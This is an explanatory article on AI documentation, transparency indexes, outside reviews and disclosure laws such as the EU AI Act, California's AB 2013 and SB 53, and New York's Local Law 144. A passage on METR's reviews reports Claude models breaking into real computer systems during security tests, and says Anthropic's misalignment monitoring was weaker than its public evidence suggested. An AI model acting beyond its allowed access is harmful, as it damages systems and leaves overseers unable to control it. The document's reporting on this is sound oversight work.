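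Some companies now explain why they withhold information. Anthropic said it was protecting its competitive position when it withheld information on 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that disclosing how much computing it used in training could, combined with other facts, help rivals work out its methods. Giving a reason earns no extra credit, but it is more useful to readers than a blank because it shows that the information exists.

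A company's ranking can depend heavily on which questions are asked. xAI came joint last in the Index, but Mamirov and colleagues' scoring system put it among the leaders, at about 80%. The Index assessed an older model, Grok 3, and devotes about a third of its questions to data, computing and other inputs, about which xAI discloses very little. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, which xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 covers at length. They used three language models as judges and did not report checking the verdicts against human judgements. A buyer worried about copyright would learn more from the Index, though one worried about dangerous answers might prefer Mamirov and colleagues' system.

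### Does scoring companies make them disclose?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the Index helps to improve transparency. The eight companies assessed in both of the first two editions gained an average of 19 points in about six months on the same 100 questions. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained 1.

The strongest support for the claim is that companies released new facts while taking part. Each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions, which raised its score by an average of 14.2 points. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. It is unlikely that so many companies would have released these particular facts in the same few months if nobody had asked.

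However, the researchers had also switched from searching the web themselves in 2023 to asking companies to write reports in 2024. Some companies gained points by stating things they had never thought to publish. Scores on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies reported that they hired no outside workers to label data. That information is useful, but it doesn't show that companies had become more willing to reveal awkward facts.

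Having been scored before seems to have had little effect on a company's 2024 score. The six companies that the Index scored for the first time that year averaged 57.5, one point below the average for the eight it had already scored. If public embarrassment in 2023 had caused the improvement, the newcomers should have scored much lower. But they may have been more open from the start. Three of the six released their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

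Bommasani and colleagues recount that the three face-analysis programs that Gebru and colleagues cited had all narrowed their error gaps considerably a year after researchers published those gaps. Two programs that the first audit had not covered had gaps as large as the original ones. This is the pattern one would expect if publicity works, but the Index has no comparison as clear.

Asking companies for a report may matter more than scoring them. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. Open companies are also more likely to agree to write a report, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six questions that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as the model's weights. The gap on those questions was much narrower, at 4.6 points to 3.5. This suggests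 that writing a report leads companies to disclose more, although 13 companies are too few to be sure.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that refused said this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all such businesses. Stanford's page lists no later edition, so it is unclear whether the decline continued. Wan and colleagues expect the European Union's new disclosure duties to raise scores on training data.

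### Outsiders who can see the evidence

An index can't show whether a company describes its own model fairly, because the scorers see only what the company discloses. Someone has to compare the published document with what the company knows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has started to do this for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic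 had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In this case, incompleteness affects accuracy. Even if every sentence in a public report is true, readers can come away with too favourable a view because the unfavourable examples are missing. Checking only the published statements would not have revealed the problem.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they compared two documents by the same company without inspecting the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

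METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which concerns models that speed up AI research. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. This safeguard at least lets readers know if something important is missing.

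Outside review can also change a company's document. In its review of an earlier risk report, from February 2026, METR did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" in the section on automated research. METR (2026) then reviewed a second version and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match. In March, METR (2026) described a similar revision to a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

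Even preparing for a review can expose an omission in a published account. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The omission from the July account was a mistake, and outsiders could not have detected it from the published version alone.

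Outside reviewers are now getting more direct access to developers' records. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to work inside the company. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

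With this access, a reviewer can look for examples that a company left out, which no survey of published cards can do. Readers still have to trust the reviewer because they can't see the evidence themselves. The companies also gave this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The METR reviews concern catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't reveal that a model works badly for older patients or on scanned drawings. A city that doubts a permit vendor's accuracy figure still has to run its own test, as Seattle did.

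## What does the law require, and do firms comply?

Governments now require some kinds of documentation by law, but much of it goes only to regulators or customers. The fullest evidence on compliance comes from two rules with weak penalties or none: a New York City law on hiring tools and a British policy for government departments. The European Union's duties for high-risk systems carry far larger fines, but they don't start until December 2027.

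| Rule | Who must write what | Who sees it | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer: technical documentation and instructions for use | Authorities see the first, deployers the second | From 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, summary of training content | Authorities, customers and the public, respectively | From 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
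| California AB 2013 | Developer of generative AI: summary of training data | Public | From 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model: transparency report; the largest also publish a safety framework | Public | From 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for the largest developers only |
| US health-IT rule | Developer of certified health software: 31 facts about each predictive tool | Users of the software | 31 December 2024 to 28 December 2026 | Loss of certification |
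| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer: summary of a bias audit, notice to candidates | Public and candidates | Enforced from 5 July 2023 | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| British recording standard | Government department: record of each tool | Public | Compulsory from 2024 | None |

### High-risk systems in Europe

In the AI Act, the "provider" is normally the developer. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, such as a medical device.

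Before selling such a system, the developer must write technical documentation and then keep it up to date. An annex to the Act lists the contents, and much of the list resembles a datasheet and a model card combined. It uses the word "datasheets" for the part on where the training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The developer must also report the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, which makes disaggregated evaluation a legal duty, and include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The documentation is for inspectors, and the developer must keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities when they ask.

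Deployers receive instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. The instructions must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate". For most stand-alone systems, the developer must also put the instructions in a public EU database, but instructions for police and migration systems are excluded.

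The Act is vague about interpretability. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must include, "where applicable", information that helps explain the output. The Act doesn't require any test of whether an explanation is faithful. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation from the deployer, but the explanation only has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a deployer can describe without knowing what the model computed.

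A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving the authorities misleading information is up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states that late technical standards and slow national preparations have made the burden on firms heavier than legislators expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant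 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and change them as little as possible afterwards.

The original Act provided for a simplified documentation form for small companies. The amendment extends the lighter duties to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

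Another change could make it easier to report results for separate groups, which developers can't do without personal data. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. The amendment extends this permission, where strictly necessary, to deployers and to the makers of other systems. One of its examples of a system outside the high-risk category is software that scores applications for public permits, which can keep certain groups from using public services. A European city with a tool like CivCheck may therefore be allowed to test it for bias, but the vendor would probably not have to give the city any of the documents above.

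### General-purpose models and the Documentation Form

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and provide this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give companies that build products on the model information about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content.

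The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the first two documents. The form covers the model's design, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing and energy use, and marks who is entitled to each answer. For example, authorities are entitled to know how much energy training used, but customers are not. Signatories complete the form by the time they release the model and keep each version for ten years. They normally have 14 days to answer a customer who needs more information. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing any of the information in the form.

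A vendor that builds a permit checker on one of these models would be entitled to the customer's answers, but a city that buys the checker would not, because it deploys the finished system rather than building on the model. The city would have to get the information from its vendor, which has no general duty to pass it on.

The training summary is more useful to outsiders because the Commission's template sets thresholds. A developer that collected text from the web has to name the top 10% of the sites it used, ranked by the amount of content taken from each, so "publicly available web data" would not be an adequate answer. Small firms can name the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is less. A newspaper could check whether its site is on the list.

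The requirements have two large gaps. First, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical or customer documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary. Second, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment did not change the AI Office's timetable, and ComplexDiscovery expected the office to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 as planned.

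Most of the large American developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

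### Two laws in California

In December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI proposals before it but had passed none. Federal law also imposes no general requirement to document datasets. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, point out that federal agencies recommend documentation but don't specify a format or check whether anyone writes it. State laws cover some of what federal law does not.

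California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Before releasing or substantially changing one, the developer must post a summary of its training data on the developer's website. The law lists 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work, when the developer collected it, and whether any of it is synthetic.

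However, AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and lets developers give the number of data points as a range. It doesn't specify how precisely they must identify their sources, so OpenAI's general description of GPT-5.2's training data might meet the requirement on sources, though it would not tell a novelist whether the company had used her books. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

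SB 53 covers fewer developers but has stronger enforcement. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers releasing such a model must publish a transparency report that lists its intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must add to the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. A system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report.

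SB 53 is unusual because it covers accuracy as well as completeness. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and the largest developers may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

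The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong cybersecurity skills. OpenAI replied that the wording in question was ambiguous and that it had complied. The allegation doesn't establish a breach, but the group could make it specific only because the framework was public. The dispute also gives developers a reason to word their next frameworks more loosely.

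Nobody has an official count of how many firms comply with these laws. Both laws let developers post documents on their own websites instead of filing them in a central register, and no agency publishes a list of the firms required to post them. The EU's training summaries have the same problem. A researcher could count the published documents but would struggle to work out what share of the required documents they make up.

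### A federal model card, required and withdrawn

The American rule closest to a compulsory model card applied to software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. At the time of the rule, Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that such software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

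The rule applied to developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, as part of their certified software. They had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 "source attributes" they had to make available to users, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model could have looked up how Epic had validated it. Developers that ignored the rule risked losing their certification.

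ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical utility among the agency's reasons. The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the change in a letter to the agency, comparing the source attributes to a nutrition label and arguing that training data details could reveal whether a tool was likely to be biased. Most commenters on this part of the proposal also opposed it.

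ONC's final rule removes the model-card requirement, although the agency acted on some objections to its wider plan. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) records that ONC wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its main effective date as 28 December, so the model-card requirement will have lasted almost exactly two years.

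The agency's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The agency estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole package, not from the model cards alone.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a nurse on a night shift was never the most likely reader of a section on external validation. Some commenters said the real readers were the hospital committees that choose tools and check their safety, so a count of clicks at the bedside would miss them. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

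The discrimination rule covers these tools but puts the duty on the hospital, which has to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses factors such as race and to reduce any risk of discrimination. The source attributes included information about whether a tool uses such factors. Without them, the hospital has to ask the vendor, and Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often refused when cities asked for basic facts. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on the 31 attributes in its contract, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

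Nobody seems to have measured whether the requirement made tools safer while it was in force. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies of AI in hospitals and found that ongoing monitoring was underused and that tests for bias in subgroups were often missing. But their search ended in January 2026, only about a year after the requirement took effect, so many of the studies must have described earlier practice. Neither ONC, which withdrew the rule, nor the rule's supporters have good evidence of whether it worked.

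### What New York employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144 is older, so researchers have had time to study it. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

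The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figure. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some very uncertain figures but may hide the smallest groups.

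For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit summaries and notices to candidates. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The 95% figure doesn't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools at all, and others use them in ways the law doesn't cover. The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions drawn from other factors. If a recruiter gives the score no more weight than a CV or an interview, the employer can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.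 Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate who sues under federal discrimination law. A cautious lawyer might prefer the fine for not publishing, which is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

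The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When it reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. For the reasons above, these cases are only potential, but the difference suggests the department could have found far more to investigate.

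### The British register

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments fill in a record for any algorithmic tool they deploy that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. The first part of the record is a short plain-language summary, and the second gives details of the tool's owner, data, model, human oversight and risks. The government publishes the records on one website, which makes them much easier to find than New York's audit summaries.

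The standard dates from 2021, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The requirement is policy, not statute, so a department that ignores it faces no fine. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the site had held only 33 records that January. A National Audit Office survey in late 2023 had found that 37% of 87 government bodies were already using AI, often with more than one tool.

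As in New York, the gap doesn't measure non-compliance, because a tool that summarises internal emails needs no record, and departments can withhold a record for reasons such as national security. But the government could find out how much of the gap is non-compliance more easily than New York can, because it can ask its own departments for a full list of their tools, including the ones they consider out of scope and why.

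### Boilerplate, loopholes and checks

The case for compulsory documentation starts from the Transparency Index, which shows that voluntary disclosure varies widely between companies. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the least-disclosed topics, which include training data and computing. A mandate helps most with a company like the permit vendor that would not name the cities whose files it had trained on, because customers can't compare it with a more open competitor if they don't know what it left out.

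Firms may respond to disclosure rules with boilerplate. A developer that only has to fill in a field can write "may produce inaccurate results" under limitations. The risk depends a good deal on how the rule defines an adequate answer. The EU's template for training data, with its list of named sites, leaves less room for empty answers than California's "high-level summary". The New York audits contain specific numbers because the city prescribed the formula. But a rigid formula may measure the wrong thing, since a selection rate does not measure whether the tool picks good employees.

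Firms can also decide that the rules don't cover them, and New York's experience makes this the more serious objection. Under the EU's 2024 Act, a developer whose system does a job on the high-risk list can similarly conclude that it isn't high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act at least requires the developer to write down its reasoning and register the system, which is more than New York requires of employers.

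Under the 2026 amendment, part of a product now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is safety, and the provider determines that purpose. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency are outside the definition. Legislators had a fair reason for the change, because the old wording might have covered a great many harmless features. The European Union also kept the definition tied to systems that could harm people or property. Even so, two companies could sell nearly identical software for a machine, one to prevent accidents and the other to improve efficiency, and only the first might have to write the technical documentation.

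Documentation rules also do little unless somebody checks the documents against what the system does. A Medicare pilot gives an idea of what such checks can find. In six states, the programme pays vendors to use AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and part of their pay comes from the savings on treatments they refuse. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%.

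A vendor could have filled in all 31 source attributes without revealing that figure, because the figure comes from using the system, not developing it. The government used its records to send compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. But it didn't announce the demands, and patients and hospitals learned of them only because an outside group sued. If the EU's technical documentation stays in regulators' files too, a hospital may not find out that an inspector has caught its vendor overstating a tool's accuracy.

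## Does writing documentation change what developers do?

Rules requiring documentation might do some good even without inspectors, if answering the questions led developers to find and fix faults. Gebru and colleagues had this in mind when they asked dataset creators to read a datasheet's questions before collecting any data.

Suppose a company that makes permit-checking software starts a datasheet and notices that its training files include no scanned drawings. Entering "no scanned drawings" under composition records the problem but does not change the system. To change it, the company must collect scans or make the software reject scanned drawings. An applicant whose city never read the datasheet benefits only if the company makes such a change.

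The two main experiments measured noticing and writing down, with fewer than 25 people in each. Neither measured whether anyone changed a working system.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave a project for a chain of jewellery stores to 23 people who worked with machine learning, about a third of them students. The chain wanted software to find faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had deliberately skewed so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

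The participants had 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the photographs, and they talked aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
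| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

During the task, 64% of the datasheet group raised an issue, compared with 33% of the others. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet group's favour about 15% of the time. Boyd concludes that the datasheet group mentioned issues "earlier and more often", but "earlier" means during the task instead of in the interview. She did not report how many minutes people took to raise an issue, because she could not always tell when vague unease became a definite concern.

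Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another joked about many of its answers, then read that no one had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "I'm starting to think other thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand".

These engineers, however, were reading a datasheet that Boyd had written, and it was franker than most published documents. It acknowledged that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. The experiment therefore partly tested whether engineers would notice a problem that someone had already pointed out. The result matters to a team reusing another team's data, but it is weak evidence that writing a datasheet would have helped the original team.

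The datasheet may also have affected what people said more than what they noticed. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named an issue by the end, so some may have seen it earlier and thought it irrelevant to the task. The only person who never named an issue had a datasheet but didn't open it. If a simple question works this well, a colleague asking it might help as much as a long form. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people may learn to answer a routine question with an automatic "no".

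The engineers could only describe what they planned to do about the problems. Four engineers, all with datasheets, considered replacing the photographs, perhaps because they knew more about where the photographs came from. But the engineer who considered stopping the project had no datasheet.

Engineers who noticed that the dataset was skewed did not always know what to do about it, and some of their plans were poor. One engineer without a datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin in existing photographs. Another, who had a datasheet, considered the same idea but dropped it because faces differ in more than colour. Those who wanted a better mix of faces disagreed about whether it should match the stores' customers, match the American population or include equal numbers from each group.

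### A model card beside the code

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied people writing model documentation. They first checked 132 published documents, 102 of them model cards, for 22 kinds of information. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue or gave measurements to support the discussion.

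Hugging Face labels each model's description "Model Card" and offers guidance on writing one, but its descriptions contained about as much information as descriptions on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. The label and guidance seem to have had little effect on what developers wrote.

Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code, run it and keep notes. It shows the sections of a model card next to the code, explains each one and links to good examples. It also links sections to the relevant code. When the writer exports the card, DocML warns them about any empty sections.

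Sixteen people took part in a test of DocML, eight using it and eight working without it. All of them were told about model cards beforehand. Each person received a notebook and an incomplete model card containing three planted errors, such as a description of the data that didn't match the notebook. In the first task, they chose between two models and completed the card. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

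| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added ethical considerations | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| People who kept the card and the notebook's notes consistent in the first task | 6 | 2 |

Of the three who wrote about ethics, one described the sensitive information the model used and its likely effect on two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. All three were in the DocML group, which would happen by chance 10% of the time if DocML made no difference. Because of a technical fault, one of them got access to DocML only at the end of the second task. Without that person, two of the seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics and none of the eight in the other group did, which would happen by chance 20% of the time.

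The planted errors are the best test of accuracy because they had known right answers, and each group fixed only about two-fifths of them. DocML warned people about empty sections but not about false statements. Its links to the code were meant to make checking easier, and they did reduce searching, but people didn't catch more errors. The people using DocML also added fewer new sections overall. They had 20 minutes for each task, so time spent reading about ethics may have left less for checking facts.

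The improvement in consistency is the largest of the three results, though it follows almost automatically from DocML keeping the card inside the notebook. It would still be useful to a company whose cards go out of date when engineers change the code.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study can't show much about whether prompts work outside the lab. All the participants had just heard about model cards, so even those without DocML had received a reminder. Those with DocML were still learning to use it, which may have hidden some of its benefits. But people who read a prompt carefully in their first hour may ignore it after six months.

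The researchers also compared what people wrote, not the models they built. A developer who writes "this model uses race" might then remove race from the model, test its effect or do nothing. A count of written concerns can also miss some that developers noticed. Toma and colleagues cite a qualitative study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

### Answering every question without thinking about harm

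Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They then gave each person the full list of datasheet questions as a 15-page form, asked them to use it to describe a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again afterwards.

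The practitioners mostly found documentation useful, such as for training new colleagues and keeping knowledge when someone left. But they did not connect the questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Five answered with some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Others mentioned only uses that company policy or regulations already restricted. When asked about future harms, one said they "cannot predict the future".

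Many answers were very short. When asked to describe the labels in a dataset, one person replied only that the comments were labelled. Another said people could get through the form with a "minimal amount of information and still be okay".

A few people did describe the kind of reflection Gebru and colleagues hoped for. One called the exercise "thought provoking" and started thinking about other datasets while filling in the form. The study had no comparison group and did not follow the datasets afterwards, so it can't show whether such thoughts led to anything.

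Heger and colleagues say that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. They deliberately left out the guidance on when to answer each question, and they didn't adapt the questions to the company's work. The datasets already existed, so the questions couldn't change how anyone collected them. Ten of the 14 participants also chose data that arrives continuously, although the form is meant for datasets that rarely change. The study still shows that competent people can answer the questions without considering harm.

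These results may seem to conflict with Boyd's because the two groups had different tasks. Boyd's engineers only had to react to frank answers they were given, while Heger and colleagues' participants had to think of the dangers themselves, in data they knew well and already considered acceptable. A reviewer from another team might therefore benefit more from a datasheet's questions than the dataset's creator would.

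### Why developers neglect the work

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study felt that documentation took time away from the work that mattered. One, whose job was to ship products, said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork". Several thought the code was the best record of what they had done, although readers can't tell from code why a team left a group of people out of its data.

One team had been using a model trained on a dataset whose origin nobody had recorded. A member described the data as very useful but "useless just because there was no documentation on it". Before the study began, this failure had already led the team to start keeping its own short record of where data came from.

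Whether companies document their data also depends on money and on what clients demand. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) observed work at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that collect and label images for clients. They interviewed 30 people, including staff there, managers at other data-processing companies and engineers who build image-recognition products. Engineers described documentation as optional work that their deadlines left no time for. An employee in Buenos Aires explained that if a client buys 80 hours of work and documentation takes 20, it isn't profitable. An intern auditing the Sofia company's practices said documentation would become more transparent if customers demanded it, but she had never heard of one doing so.

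Clients also kept details of their products secret, which limited what the labelling companies could write down. Workers had reason to dislike some of the records. The Buenos Aires company recorded who was responsible for each mistake, even when colleagues corrected it before the client saw it.

People can notice a problem and go ahead anyway, as happened on one of the Sofia company's projects. A client building an identification system ordered photographs of faces in five ethnic categories. The company's founder thought it "very debatable" that five categories could cover the world's people, but the company's job was to supply what the client ordered. A datasheet could list the five categories accurately without mentioning that the people collecting the pictures had doubts about them or had no say in choosing them. Winecoff and Bogen also found that documentation falls short of its aims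 partly because of organisational and personal constraints on ethical action.

Developers who share models openly seem to worry less about secrecy. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that 65.7% of people publishing models on Hugging Face cited time pressure as a barrier to documentation, 40.0% cited technical complexity, and only 13.2% cited the risk of helping competitors. These figures don't contradict Miceli and colleagues' findings about commercial work, because people who publish their models are presumably less secretive than most.

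Outside demand does seem to make a difference in a related practice, explaining models' decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, describes German practitioners whose employers had formal requirements for such explanations, shaped by regulation, clients' wishes and the companies' own risk management. For documentation, however, the review finds that standards differ between teams and that no one is clearly responsible for the work.

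### Fifty-one tools and little testing

Researchers have mostly responded by designing more forms and software. In early 2025, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues searched for publications on dataset documentation and reviewed 59, which together proposed 51 tools. Of these, 31 appeared between 2022 and 2024.

The designers disagreed about what makes documentation valuable. Some wanted dataset creators to reflect, some wanted users to be able to inspect the data quickly, and others wanted to repair messy collections of files. A tool built for one of these purposes can defeat another. One group shortened the datasheet and dropped the questions meant to prompt reflection, without discussing what might be lost.

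Most of the publications gave little evidence that their tools achieved their goals, though Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues name Boyd's study as one of the exceptions. The designers of 30 of the 51 tools didn't mention involving users or other stakeholders. The designers of only two described both consulting these people and building what they learned into the tool.

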